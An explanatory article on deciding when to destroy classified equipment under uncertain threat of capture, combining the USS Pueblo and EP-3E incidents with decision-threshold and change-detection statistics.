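# When to trigger destruction of sensitive equipment under ambiguous threat of capture

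## What emergency destruction is and why its timing is hard

Emergency destruction means destroying classified equipment, documents or data in a hurry because an adversary may capture them or they may be lost. Armed forces and intelligence agencies prepare for it wherever they keep secrets in places they may not be able to hold. A US Defense Department security checklist of June 2026, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Classified Emergency Destruction Plans* (2026), requires local plans to protect, remove or destroy classified material in events ranging from fire and natural disaster to terrorism and enemy action. Under a US Army training text, *Emergency Measures*, a commander may move the material out, lock it in secure storage or destroy it, but should consider the first two options before destroying it. A crew surrounded at sea can do neither of these, because it cannot send its papers away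 and the enemy will soon capture any safe on board.

The trigger is the order, event or sensor reading that starts destruction. It may come from a commander's judgement, a written rule, a sensor inside a device or, on an uncrewed machine, some combination of signals. A good trigger comes early enough for destruction to finish, but not so early that people destroy working equipment unnecessarily.

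Two incidents are unusually well documented because the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for codes and signals intelligence, wrote or co-wrote damage reviews that are now public. One is the capture of USS Pueblo, a small US Navy ship that collected radio and radar signals off North Korea. On 23 January 1968, just outside North Korean territorial waters, North Korean vessels surrounded the ship, fired on it and boarded it, as Cox (2018) recounts in *The Seizure of USS Pueblo (AGER-2)*. North Korea held the crew for eleven months.

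The EP-3E is a US Navy aircraft that does similar work from the air. According to the US Navy and NSA's *EP 3 Damage Assessment*, a Chinese fighter collided with an EP-3E about 70 nautical miles from Hainan Island on 1 April 2001, and the EP-3E's crew of 24 landed the damaged plane at an airfield on the island, where China detained them for 11 days.

### Wrecking a machine and erasing a key

According to NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, the secret material aboard Pueblo included four types of cipher machine (which scramble messages so that only someone with the right key can read them), printed key lists and key cards, repair manuals, and some 400 documents on signals intelligence. The EP-3E carried later equivalents and six portable computers holding analysis software and reference files.

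A cipher machine and its key need different treatment. Destroying the machine means wrecking it so thoroughly that nobody can learn from the remains, especially the circuits inside. Pueblo's crew attacked the intercept receivers with axes and sledgehammers. The blows ruined the front panels and jammed the equipment in its racks, but left most of the insides intact. NSA estimated that about 5 percent of the equipment was damaged beyond repair or use.

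A key is a stream of random numbers that determines how a cipher machine varies its scrambling from one character to the next, so it can be erased without destroying the machine. Zeroization means erasing keys or other secrets from a device's memory so that nobody can recover them. The *zeroization* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology requires that, once a key is erased, "no information about its value can be recovered". A narrower definition in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* covers only the removal of a key from cipher equipment. The EP-3E's crew left sixteen cipher devices on the aircraft, whole but zeroized. Zeroization on those models overwrites the memory several times with ones and zeros, and the U.S. Navy and NSA rated it completely effective. The devices still worked, and a user with a fresh key could have sent messages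 on them again.

Erasing the key is enough for most purposes because NSA assumes that any cipher device it issues will one day fall into enemy hands. It therefore makes secrecy depend on the key, which users normally change every day. If a key may have been captured, authorities can also replace it everywhere it is used, so that the captured copy stops being useful. This is called key supersession. After the EP-3E landed, US authorities replaced every key at risk within 15 hours except the worldwide key for the Global Positioning System, which had some 250,000 users and took until 12 April.

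Supersession, however, protects only future messages. An adversary who has recorded old radio traffic can still read it with the old key. Pueblo had keys from November and December 1967 aboard that the crew should already have destroyed, and NSA had to treat everything any holder had sent under them as exposed. Consistent with this, the US Army training text *Emergency Destruction* puts current and superseded keys first on its list of nine priorities and classified machine parts seventh.

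Evaluators have disagreed about how much the loss of cipher machines matters once the keys are safe. NSA's review of the Pueblo capture put the threat to US communications from the lost machines at "zero to minimal". Other evaluators, quoted in DVIDS's *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)*, called the probable loss of the machines' logic a "major intelligence coup" and feared long-term effects on technology and doctrine. *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo* (Mobley, 2015) notes that from 1967 the Walker spy ring was passing US keys to the Soviet Union, which the reviewers did not know. The Soviets might therefore have combined stolen keys with captured machines. NSA's assessment was sound only on the assumption that the adversary would not get the keys some other way.

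Documents and software have no such fallback. An adversary who reads a manual on how the United States tracks a foreign navy's signals keeps that knowledge, and nobody can supersede it. The EP-3E incident is nearly a controlled comparison, since one crew handled both kinds of material on the same flight. The U.S. Navy and NSA rated the damage from lost cipher equipment and keys as low, and the damage to tactical signals intelligence as medium, meaning that recovery would take a concerted effort. The losses included a laptop containing signal-analysis tools with their source code, tutorials and sample signals, enough for a competent engineer to extend the tools.

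Both reviews use the word compromise, which means that an adversary has gained, or is presumed to have gained, access to secret material. The presumption matters because the evidence is usually poor after a capture, and one official definition that NIST lists calls for a judgement based on the preponderance of the evidence. Pueblo's crew burned or tore up some of the ship's keys but could not say which, so NSA presumed that North Korea might have them all. Owners must do as much work to replace a key burned without a record as one that the enemy holds.

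### The four outcomes

Set against what the adversary then does, a decision to destroy or to wait can end in four ways.

| | Capture follows | No capture follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Crew or device destroys the secrets in time** | The adversary gets the hardware without the secrets | False alarm: the secrets are safe, but a working capability is gone |
| **Crew or device does not destroy them in time** | Late trigger: compromise | Nothing is lost and the mission goes on |

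A false alarm is destruction triggered when no capture was coming. A late trigger starts destruction too late to finish before capture, or never starts it. Pueblo belongs in the lower left cell, although its crew destroyed a good deal. The EP-3E belongs in the upper left for most of its keys and in the lower left for most of its signals-intelligence material.

When capture is coming, destroying the equipment loses the owner almost nothing, since it would be lost anyway. But a crew that smashes its receivers and then sails home has lost them unnecessarily. The decision therefore depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a late trigger, and on how likely capture seems. Above some probability of capture, destroying the equipment does less harm on average than waiting.

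Even afterwards, it is not always clear whether the threat of capture was real. If a patrol boat turns away after a crew has burned its papers, the crew may never learn whether the boat meant to board. Destroying equipment too late leads to inquiries and long reports, while a false alarm may produce only a request for new equipment, so the public record probably overrepresents late destruction.

### Why the moment is ambiguous

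Harassment, accident and seizure can look the same for the first minutes, and sometimes for the first hour. Crews of ships and aircraft that collect intelligence near other countries' coasts expect to be approached. Cox notes that in the 1960s vessels on such missions were harassed fairly regularly, and that both sides kept to unwritten limits. Pueblo's sister ship Banner had sailed the same route about a year earlier. North Korea harassed it but did not stop it, according to NSA's *The TRS Program Part II*, an agency history of these ships. A captain who knew that record had some reason to expect the same from the first North Korean vessel. Destroying everything sensitive at each close approach would have left the ship unable to do its job on an ordinary patrol. Even visibly preparing for a fight was risky, because Pueblo had orders to avoid provoking an incident.

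Warnings from outside were no clearer. NSA sent a message on 29 December 1967 about North Korea's past attacks on ships and aircraft off its coast, but according to Mobley, it did not contain the word "warning" and officials restricted who received it.

Accidents also make the timing hard to judge, because a crew trying to stay alive may know it is in an emergency but not whether it faces capture. The EP-3E's commander told the crew to prepare to bail out, then to prepare to ditch (come down on the sea), and finally chose to land, all in under half an hour. Each of those outcomes exposes the secrets to a different degree. If the aircraft sinks in deep water, its papers may be out of reach, but on a foreign runway a team with a van could remove them in an hour.

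Destroying sensitive equipment takes time, so waiting until capture is certain can leave too little time to finish. Destruction succeeds only if the detection delay (the time between the start of a real threat and the moment the trigger fires) plus the time the work takes is less than the time the adversary needs. Pueblo's crew had 20 to 40 minutes between starting destruction and being boarded, with a few axes and sledgehammers and far too much paper. To finish, they would have had to begin while the North Korean vessels were still only circling, when the evidence of a seizure was weakest. Slower destruction requires acting under more doubt, whereas the owner of a device that can zeroize its memory in seconds can wait much longer for better evidence.

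Destruction is also hard to reverse. A crew at sea cannot replace a burned codebook or repair a smashed receiver, and it may need some of what it destroys within the hour. On the EP-3E, destroying the communications equipment left the aircrew unable to contact its own side until after landing. It regained contact only because an officer remembered the frequency of one satellite radio and nobody had yet zeroized that radio's encryption device. Zeroization is easier to reverse, but only if someone holds another copy of the key and can deliver it, and delivery is hard when a ship is far from port.

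Crews can make the decision easier by destroying material in stages. In precautionary destruction, as a Navy training slide in FAS's *Precautionary Destruction* describes it, a unit destroys early the material it does not need to keep operating, above all publications. Losing this material does little harm if the alarm proves false, so a unit can destroy it on slight evidence and leave the harder decision about the keys and machines in use for later. It is better still not to carry surplus material. NSA judged that the most significant cryptographic loss from the Pueblo was the unnecessary capture of excess equipment and material.

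### Machines with no crew

Some devices have long had to protect secret data with no one present. Tamper detection is sensing that someone is opening, drilling or otherwise interfering with a device, and tamper response is the device's reaction, usually zeroization. Such a device monitors its own casing. Detecting that the vehicle carrying it has drifted off course or been captured is a broader problem. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) recalls one such capture, China's seizure of a US underwater drone in December 2016.

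AI models raise the question again because they put a valuable secret on this kind of hardware. The U.S. Navy and NSA concluded in 2001 that capabilities "reside in software, not hardware", and an AI model on a drone or ground vehicle is an extreme example. Its abilities lie in its weights, the learned numbers that anyone who also has the model's design can use to run it. Weights resemble the EP-3E's analysis software more than its keys in that no supersession can make a captured copy stop working. But a device can erase its weights, or store them in encrypted form and erase only the key. An unmanned vehicle has no commander aboard to judge when to do this. The most obvious sign of trouble is a lost link, the loss of radio contact with its operators, which can be caused by a hill, a failed antenna, jamming or capture. If the vehicle erases its model at every lost link, it may lose its ability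 to see or steer when nobody can help it. If it waits until someone opens the casing, it can erase the model only if it still has power and a few seconds to act.

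## How to weigh destroying too early against destroying too late

A crew that cannot know whether capture is coming can still compare the average loss from each mistake. Let p be the probability that capture is coming, L the loss if the adversary captures the material intact, and K the loss if the crew destroys the material and no capture comes. L and K can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

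A crew that waits loses L with probability p, so waiting costs pL on average. A crew that destroys everything in time loses something only if the alarm was false. That happens with probability 1 − p, so destroying costs (1 − p)K on average. Destroying is therefore the cheaper choice when

pL > (1 − p)K, or equivalently p > K / (K + L).

Destroying does less harm on average than waiting when the probability of capture is above K / (K + L), called the threshold probability. The threshold depends only on the ratio of K to L. If losing the material is nine times as bad as destroying it needlessly (K = 1, L = 9), the threshold is 10 percent. If losing it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

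If a crew sets a low threshold and destroys its material whenever the probability of capture is exactly 1 percent, the destruction will turn out to have been unnecessary 99 times out of 100. With L = 99 those decisions are still sound, because the one real capture would have done as much harm as the 99 false alarms together. But a superior who judges each decision by its outcome will count the false alarms as mistakes.

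Doctors face a similar choice when a patient may be ill, since treatment helps the ill and can harm the healthy. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat without further tests. The benefit of treating an ill patient corresponds to L, and the harm of treating a healthy one to K.

The formula is exact only if destruction is instant and complete, if the crew must destroy the material now or lose the chance, and if destroying it causes no loss when capture follows. Emergencies at sea or in the air seldom meet any of these conditions.

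### When destruction takes time

Suppose that destroying everything takes D minutes. If capture interrupts the work, the share finished is the number of minutes between starting and capture, divided by D. In a hypothetical case, D is 60 minutes and the adversary boards at minute 90. A crew that starts at minute 30 finishes everything, one that starts at minute 60 finishes 50 percent, and one that starts at minute 80 finishes 17 percent.

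Those shares measure work, but some of the material matters far more than the rest. The total loss is again 99 units, now divided among three kinds of material. The keys account for 60 units and take 10 minutes to destroy, the manuals for 30 units and 20 minutes, and the receivers for 9 units and 30 minutes. The table gives the loss that remains when the adversary boards.

| Destruction starts | Work finished | Loss if every minute of work protects equal value | Loss if the crew destroys keys, then manuals, then receivers | Loss if the crew destroys receivers, then manuals, then keys |
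|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 30 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minute 60 | 50% | 49.5 | 9 | 90 |
| Minute 80 | 17% | 82.5 | 39 | 96 |

The best order for destroying equipment is by loss averted per minute of work, which is 6 units for the keys, 1.5 for the manuals and 0.3 for the receivers. The Army's training text gives much the same order. A crew that starts with the keys at minute 80 ends up better off than one that starts with the receivers at minute 60. A crew that follows the best order does not need to know when boarding will come, because at any minute it has protected about as much as it could have in that time.

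The threshold also rises when the crew has too little time to finish destroying the equipment. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2018) extends the medical version to treatments that sometimes fail, and the same method works for destruction that may be incomplete. If the crew can destroy only a share s of the value before capture, destroying averts sL instead of L, and the threshold becomes K / (K + sL). With K = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 1 percent if the crew can destroy all of the value, 2 percent if it can destroy half, and nearly 6 percent if it can destroy a sixth.

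A crew short of time should require stronger evidence before destroying equipment that the first blow ruins, because a false alarm still causes the full loss K while the work protects less. Pueblo's crew, hammering at its receivers, came close to incurring all of K for very little protection. A crew burning paper can stop if it learns the alarm was false and keep what is left, so K shrinks along with s and the threshold stays near its original level.

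The now-or-never condition matters more. In the invented case, minute 30 is the last start that still lets the crew finish. If the crew knew the timetable, waiting until then would cost nothing and might bring better evidence, so it should wait even with p above the threshold. After minute 30, waiting has a price. Suppose the crew expects news in m minutes that will settle whether the threat is real. If every minute of work protects equal value, waiting for the news costs pL × m/D on average, against (1 − p)K for destroying at once. Waiting pays as long as

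m < D × (1 − p)K / (pL).

With p at 10 percent, K = 1, L = 99 and D = 60, that comes to about five and a half minutes. A crew that plans to destroy the keys first can wait 30 minutes for its news, because a late start then leaves only the last of the receivers unfinished. For the first half hour, each minute of delay exposes 0.3 units instead of 1.65. Sorting the material before a patrol therefore gives the crew more time to decide during one, as does faster destruction. If D falls from 60 minutes to 10, the last safe start moves from minute 30 to minute 80.

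No crew knows the timetable, of course. It has to infer from what it sees whether a threat has begun at all.

### How long to keep watching

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics for this kind of inference. An observer receives a stream of readings whose behaviour changes at an unknown moment, and wants to raise an alarm soon after the change without raising too many false alarms before it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, quote a popular definition of the task as deciding that "a definite change has occurred, as opposed to normal fluctuations". The methods came largely from factory quality control.

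Suppose a lookout scores a nearby vessel's behaviour once a minute. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 during ordinary harassment and 1 once a seizure has begun. Each score x then has a likelihood ratio r = e^(x − 0.5), which is how many times as probable that score is in a seizure as in harassment. A score of 1.5 is 2.7 times as probable in a seizure, and a score of 0 is 0.6 times as probable.

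The Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev attacked the problem by tracking the probability that the change has already happened. Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, showed that for a set probability of false alarm, the method with the shortest average delay relies on this running probability. It needs one more input, ρ, the chance that a threat begins in any given minute. As Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, set it out, the observer makes two updates each minute:

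q = p + (1 − p)ρ, which allows for a threat that has just begun;

new p = qr / (qr + 1 − q), which takes in the latest score.

The alarm sounds the first time p reaches a fixed threshold. If ρ is 1 percent and the lookout records a score of 1 every minute, p is 1.6 percent after one minute, 14 percent after four and 59 percent after eight. A threshold of 10 percent would trigger the alarm on the fourth score, and a threshold of 50 percent on the eighth.

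The best level for this alarm is not simply K / (K + L). *The Wiener Disorder Problem with Finite Horizon* describes the standard version, in which the observer minimises a weighted sum of the false-alarm probability and the expected delay, so every extra minute adds the same penalty. Gapeev and Shiryaev (2013), in *Bayesian quickest detection problems for some diffusion processes*, also solved cases in which the penalty for delay grows exponentially. Emergency destruction fits neither model. Delay does no harm until the last safe start, does serious harm over the next D minutes, and does no further harm after that because nothing remains to save.

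Shiryaev's method also depends on ρ, and a ship's captain has little basis for saying how likely a seizure is to begin in the next minute. E. S. Page had proposed a method in 1954 that does without it, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. The observer keeps a running total W, adds the natural logarithm of r for each new reading, and resets W to zero whenever it would go negative:

new W = max(0, W + ln r).

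The alarm sounds when the running total W reaches a fixed threshold. In the lookout's case ln r is the score minus 0.5, so scores of 0.2, −0.4, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.3 give totals of 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.1. During harassment the total tends to fall back to zero, and during a seizure it rises. Because of the reset, quiet days can't build up a negative total that would delay the alarm when a real threat begins.

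How fast can any such method be? Gary Lorden, a statistician whose early work on the subject grew, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, out of collaborations with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gave the answer that the field still uses. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, treated the alarm as a problem of when best to stop watching. He required the average time between false alarms to be at least some number γ, and looked for the method with the shortest average delay in the worst case. For large γ no method can do better than a delay of roughly

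ln(γ) / I,

where I is the average information per observation about whether the change has happened. Page's method attains this bound as γ grows, and George Moustakides later proved it exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion.

Once the change has happened, the running total W climbs by an average of I per observation. An alarm height of ln(γ) is enough to keep false alarms at least γ observations apart on average, and dividing that height by I gives the formula's delay. In the lookout's case I is 0.5, because scores that average 1 raise the total by an average of 0.5 a minute.

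| Shift in the scores when a seizure begins | I | Delay for γ = 1,000 | Delay for γ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 0.125 | 55 observations | 111 observations |
| One standard deviation | 0.5 | 14 | 28 |
| Two standard deviations | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay. Simulations of Shiryaev's method that Veeravalli and Banerjee report, with the same shift of one standard deviation, closely match this result. The average delay was 13.9 observations when the false-alarm probability was 5.6 in a thousand, and 27.6 when it was 5.6 in a million. Even an observer who tolerated a false alarm about one time in eight needed seven observations on average.

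With one score a minute, γ = 1,000 gives a false alarm about every 17 hours on watch, and γ = 1,000,000 gives one in just under two years. Suppose a threat begins at minute 0, the adversary boards at minute 90, and the crew needs an hour for destruction. The crew then has 30 minutes to notice the threat. On average, the alarm comes with 16 minutes to spare at γ = 1,000 but only 2 minutes at γ = 1,000,000, so at the higher setting it often comes too late. If the seizure shifts the scores by only half a standard deviation, the average alarm comes far too late at both settings.

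Better evidence therefore shortens the delay more than a looser trigger does. Quadrupling I cuts the delay to a quarter, whereas accepting a thousand times as many false alarms only halves it. More frequent readings help only if each one adds new information. A lookout who records the same range every ten seconds instead of every minute gains hardly any information.

Average delay is also a questionable target for a crew with a deadline. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration (2022)* notes that the usual criteria may not suit cases where detection outside a fixed window causes too large a loss. In *Multiple Optimality Properties of the Shewhart Test*, Moustakides (2014) aimed for a high probability of detection instead of a short average delay. The best method was then Walter Shewhart's control chart, which ignores past readings and sounds an alarm when a single reading crosses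 a limit. This gives some theoretical support to rules based on one dramatic event, such as a shot or a boarding party. Such a rule can still fail when the method of destruction is slow, because the event may come too late for destruction to finish.

### A separate threshold for each step

The example so far assumes the crew destroys everything or nothing. In practice the crew has several kinds of material, and a false alarm does a different amount of harm for each. The earlier losses stay the same, but each step now has its own K. The numbers are again invented.

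| Step | K | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn manuals that the crew does not need on this patrol | 0.3 | 30 | 1% |
| Zeroize keys when the crew can reload them within the hour | 1 | 60 | 1.6% |
| Zeroize keys when no fresh copy can reach the crew | 10 | 60 | 14% |
| Smash the receivers | 20 | 9 | 69% |

A crew with a single trigger for everything can lose more on average than one that follows these separate thresholds, because it zeroizes the keys too late and destroys the receivers too early. If the keys are reloadable, the three jobs combined have K = 21.3 and L = 99, so the single threshold is about 18 percent. At p = 10 percent, the single-trigger crew does nothing and has an average loss of 9.9. The crew with separate thresholds burns the manuals and zeroizes the keys, and its average loss is about 2.1. At p = 30 percent, the single-trigger crew destroys everything, including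 receivers it will probably still need. Its average loss is 14.9, compared with 3.6 for the other crew.

The two rows for the keys differ only in whether the crew can undo the step. If somebody can send the key again, erasing it leaves the crew without secure communications for an hour, so a small chance of capture justifies erasing it. If nobody can, the crew loses secure communications for the rest of the voyage and should wait until the probability of capture is about nine times as high. A step the crew can undo also lets it respond to later news. If the vessel turns away ten minutes after the crew erases the key, the crew can reload the key, but it can't restore a receiver it has destroyed.

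Preparation should have the lowest threshold, because opening the safes, sorting papers into bags and bringing up the tools destroys nothing. Suppose these jobs cause 0.1 units of disruption and save 10 minutes later. If every minute of work protects equal value and the crew would otherwise run out of time, those minutes are worth 16.5 units, so the threshold is 0.1/16.5, or about 0.6 percent. A crew that starts preparing at the first ambiguous approach will nearly always waste a little effort.

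Gathering more information is another step that gives up little. In Pauker and Kassirer's approach, doctors withhold treatment when disease is improbable, treat at once when it is probable enough, and order a test only in between. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a similar scheme for detecting a change. The observer takes readings only while the running probability of a change is above a low level, and raises the alarm when it reaches a high one. For normally distributed readings and moderate false-alarm probabilities, this scheme cut the number of readings by more than half while keeping the delay within 10 percent of that of Shiryaev's method. A ship's captain can likewise turn away from the coast to see whether the other vessel follows, or ask headquarters what it knows.

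Such a test is worth the time only if its result could change the decision. Suppose p is 30 percent, and a reassuring reply from headquarters would lower it to 5 percent while a worrying one would raise it to 80 percent. Reloadable keys have a threshold of 1.6 percent, which p would exceed after either reply, so the crew should zeroize them without waiting. The receivers have a threshold of 69 percent, so the reply would determine whether to destroy them.

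The one hard case left is material that is valuable, slow to destroy and impossible to restore. Because of its K, the owner needs strong evidence before destroying it, but because of its D, destruction has to start early. No choice of threshold removes that conflict. The owner can only make destruction faster, arrange a way to restore the material, or send less of it.

### Guesses, and an adversary who watches

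Nobody measures L before a capture, and evaluators can disagree about it afterwards, as they did over Pueblo's cipher machines. But a crew can often decide without an exact value. If L is between 9 and 99 times K, the threshold is between 1 and 10 percent. Anywhere in that range, destroying is the better choice at p = 30 percent and waiting is better at p = 0.5 percent.

Between those limits, a crew that is unsure of L should use its average value. If 9 and 99 seem equally plausible, the average is 54 and the threshold is 1.8 percent, which is much closer to the cautious end than to the middle. A crew that is unsure how bad a loss would be should therefore destroy earlier if the range extends much further upward than downward.

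The probability p is harder to estimate, because captures are rare. Suppose a navy has recorded 200 close approaches to its ships and one seizure. That suggests a probability of 0.5 percent, but standard confidence limits on one event in 200 run from about 0.01 to 2.8 percent, so p could be above or below a 1 percent threshold. An officer on the bridge is unlikely to estimate it better under fire. Planners ashore can at least settle K and L in advance and decide which visible events would push p past each threshold, so that the crew has to recognise an event instead of estimating a probability.

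The adversary can also influence p. *Sequential change detection revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) distinguishes the classic criteria by what they assume about when the change occurs. Shiryaev's criterion assumes a random time, independent of the observations. Lorden's also covers a change whose timing depends on earlier observations, and Veeravalli and Banerjee describe it as a contest with an adversary who sees the same readings and picks the worst moment to begin. A patrol-boat captain who can watch his target's reactions is close to that adversary, so Lorden's pessimistic criterion is appropriate here. Page's method performs well against him because its running total never falls below zero. The worst he can do is begin when the total is zero, and the delays in the table above already account for that.

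A real adversary chooses what a seizure looks like as well as when it begins, but the basic theory models only the timing. If his boats approach exactly as they do in ordinary harassment, each reading carries almost no information, I falls towards zero, and the delay grows without limit. One partial remedy in Veeravalli and Banerjee is to list the plausible forms of harassment and of attack and, where the mathematics allows it, build the test around the pair that is hardest to tell apart. This test is slower against a clumsy attack but keeps its performance against a disguised one. It cannot help if the attack looks exactly like harassment until the boarding party jumps across.

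Feints take even less effort. If the adversary makes n false approaches for every real one, and all of them look alike, each approach has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of leading to capture. Waiting becomes the better choice when this falls below the threshold K / (K + L), which happens when n exceeds L/K. With K = 1, that takes more than nine feints per real approach if L = 9, and more than 99 if L = 99. If there are fewer, the crew should destroy the equipment every time, and it loses K to each feint. That may be enough for the adversary, since he has disabled a working ship by sailing near it. The crew's best defence is again a small K, because a feint achieves little if the crew only has to reload a key.

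The last weak point is the premise that destruction costs nothing when capture does come. A crew may need its radios to call for help, or its computers to navigate, in the very emergency that makes it consider destroying them. The EP-3E's crew cut itself off from its own side in this way. Let H be the harm that destruction does when the threat is real. Destroying is then the cheaper choice only if pL > (1 − p)K + pH, and the threshold becomes

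K / (K + L − H).

With K = 1, L = 9 and H = 5, the threshold rises from 10 to 20 percent. If H is as large as L, no probability of capture justifies destroying the item while the crew still needs it. K and H also change from minute to minute. A radio that is vital while rescue is possible becomes worthless to its owner once boarding is certain, so the threshold for destroying it falls just as the time left to do so runs out.

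## USS Pueblo, 1968: destruction ordered when the shooting began

The captain of USS Pueblo, Commander Lloyd Bucher, used his own judgement to decide when to start destroying the ship's classified material. He gave the order on 23 January 1968, just after North Korean gunboats opened fire and about an hour and a half after the first of them had come into view. Boarders took the ship about an hour later, when most of the material was still usable.

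### The order of events

The chronology in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Pueblo III (AGER-2)* draws on a 1969 Navy court of inquiry and a 1969 House of Representatives subcommittee. When the encounter began, Pueblo was stopped near the port of Wonsan. At 12:27 it was 15.8 nautical miles from the nearest land, and North Korea claimed 12 miles of territorial sea.

| Local time | Event | Minutes left before boarding |
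|---|---|---|
| 11:50 | A North Korean submarine chaser appears, asks Pueblo's nationality and circles it twice. Bucher raises the US flag. | 162 |
| About 12:20 | Three torpedo boats join the submarine chaser. | 132 |
| 12:27 | The submarine chaser signals "Heave to or I will open fire on you." Bucher replies that he is in international waters. | 125 |
| About 13:00 | The vessels surround Pueblo while two fighter jets circle. Bucher tells the crew to prepare to destroy classified material. An armed party boards a torpedo boat, which backs towards Pueblo, and Bucher heads for the open sea. | 92 |
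| 13:27 | The submarine chaser opens fire. Bucher orders emergency destruction and then sounds general quarters, the alarm that sends the whole crew to battle stations. | 65 |
| 13:34 | Bucher stops the ship and the firing ceases. He then follows the submarine chaser slowly towards the coast. | 58 |
| About 14:00 | Bucher stops again to check on the destruction. The North Koreans fire at close range and mortally wound a sailor. | About 30 |
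| 14:32 | Pueblo reports that boarders are coming aboard and goes off the air. | 0 |

Accounts differ most over the time of boarding. The CIA's *Chronology of Events Concerning the Seizure of the USS Pueblo* (1968), compiled two days after the seizure, lists a 13:45 message from the ship reporting a boarding. Pueblo kept transmitting for another 47 minutes, so that message probably described a failed attempt. In a 1989 reply to his critics, Bucher put the boarding at about 14:45. He also wrote that the ship had been under attack for more than two hours by the second burst of firing, which fits the chronology only if he counted from the first contact around noon.

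The time of the second stop is also disputed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia put it at about 14:30 in its findings in *Massie et al v. Government of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, a damages suit heard in 2008. But according to the CIA's list, Pueblo reported a man with a severe blast injury at 14:10, so the earlier time is more likely.

According to a newspaper account of Bucher's testimony in January 1969, in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, he ordered the destruction of secret items before he got under way, and so before any firing. The reporter probably confused two orders. Bucher's 1989 article and the official chronology both describe an order to prepare for destruction, then an order to destroy once the ship was under fire.

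### What Bucher knew

Bucher sailed with an official estimate that the risk was minimal. Rear Admiral Frank Johnson, who commanded US naval forces in Japan, made that estimate because the ship was to stay in international waters, and every higher level of command agreed (Prados and Cheevers 2014, *USS Pueblo*). Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency reasoned that North Korea had not previously intercepted US naval vessels and would probably show the same restraint as the Soviets and Chinese.

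That reasoning rested on very few cases. Mobley (2001) points out in *Pueblo* that few US ships ever approached North Korea's coast, so North Korea had seldom had one to intercept. Cox notes that nobody had forcibly boarded a US naval vessel in peacetime since 1807, but hardly any of that experience involved North Korea. Pueblo's sister ship Banner had completed 16 patrols without a seizure by the end of 1967, but mostly against other countries. Even if all 16 had been equally dangerous, 16 patrols without a seizure would be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a risk of up to about 17 percent per patrol.

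Bucher's orders also gave him reason to wait. He was to keep his machine guns covered or stowed and use them only if the threat to the ship's survival was obvious. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, Johnson had warned him not to "start a war". Bucher was also told to find out how North Korea would respond to an unarmed surveillance ship off its coast, so an approach by patrol boats was part of what he had come to observe.

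Bucher had already seen two such approaches. On 20 January a submarine chaser passed within 1,000 yards and left. On 22 January two trawlers circled Pueblo and came within about 30 yards. Bucher feared a collision, but they also left. The submarine chaser that appeared at 11:50 the next day was the third close approach in four days.

Bucher had not been told that on the night of 21 January, 31 North Korean commandos had tried to kill South Korea's president at the Blue House, the presidential residence in Seoul. Prados and Cheevers found no evidence that the US command passed this on to Pueblo, although the ship received as many as 8,000 messages about communist military activity during its mission. Bucher later came to believe that the raid had led to the attack on his ship. Either way, the raid showed that North Korea was willing to risk a war, and knowing about it should have made the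 next day's approach look more dangerous.

Other warnings had not reached him either. By Bucher's account, an officer on the Pacific Fleet's Korean intelligence desk judged the mission risky and took his objection to increasingly senior officers, who rejected it. A junior NSA analyst drafted a strong warning that recommended cancelling the patrol, but according to Mobley (2015), reviewers weakened it as it moved up the chain.

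The 12:27 threat to open fire puzzled Bucher because Pueblo was already stopped. He told his superiors what was happening and kept the ship where it was. He had kept everyone but the bridge watch off the deck to make the ship look lightly manned.

Half an hour later, the North Koreans put an armed party in a boat, hung fenders over its side and offered a pilot. This suggested they meant to board, since none of it was needed just to frighten the ship away. Bucher wrote that the harassment now seemed to be in earnest but that he "still thought it was a bluff". According to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, he also thought the North Koreans might have taken Pueblo for a South Korean ship and would leave once they realised their mistake. By then, however, Pueblo had been flying the US flag for about an hour.

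The two Korean linguists on Pueblo could not follow fast radio traffic. NSA concluded that qualified linguists would have understood, 20 minutes before the first shots, that the patrol boats were manoeuvring to fire. Bucher would then have known of the threat at about 13:07.

Bucher's first reading of the situation may have been right. Mobley quotes a CIA assessment that the seizure almost certainly followed a decision at the highest levels in North Korea, but that the original intent may have been only to harass Pueblo and drive it off. On this view, North Korea may have decided to take the ship only once it seemed that no US forces were coming to help. If so, nobody could have detected a plan to capture Pueblo at noon, because North Korea had not yet made a final decision.

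The early boarding attempt counts against this view, since the armed party was in its boat little more than an hour after first contact. Mobley also argues in a 2015 article that the North Korean services could not have acted together without national direction. But Pyongyang could have prepared a seizure in advance and left the final decision until it saw how the United States reacted. In that case the danger was growing while Bucher waited, and the absence of US aircraft overhead was a sign of this.

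### How the delay compounded

The crew was not in position when Bucher gave his late destruction order. According to Cox, the emergency destruction plan assigned men to their places at general quarters, and Bucher had delayed that alarm to avoid provoking the first North Korean ship. He sounded it only after ordering the destruction. At general quarters the crew closed the ventilation, so smoke from burning documents filled the spaces where the men were working. Bucher had also changed the drill to keep men off the deck, so nobody manned the bridge telephone, over which he could have learned about the smoke.

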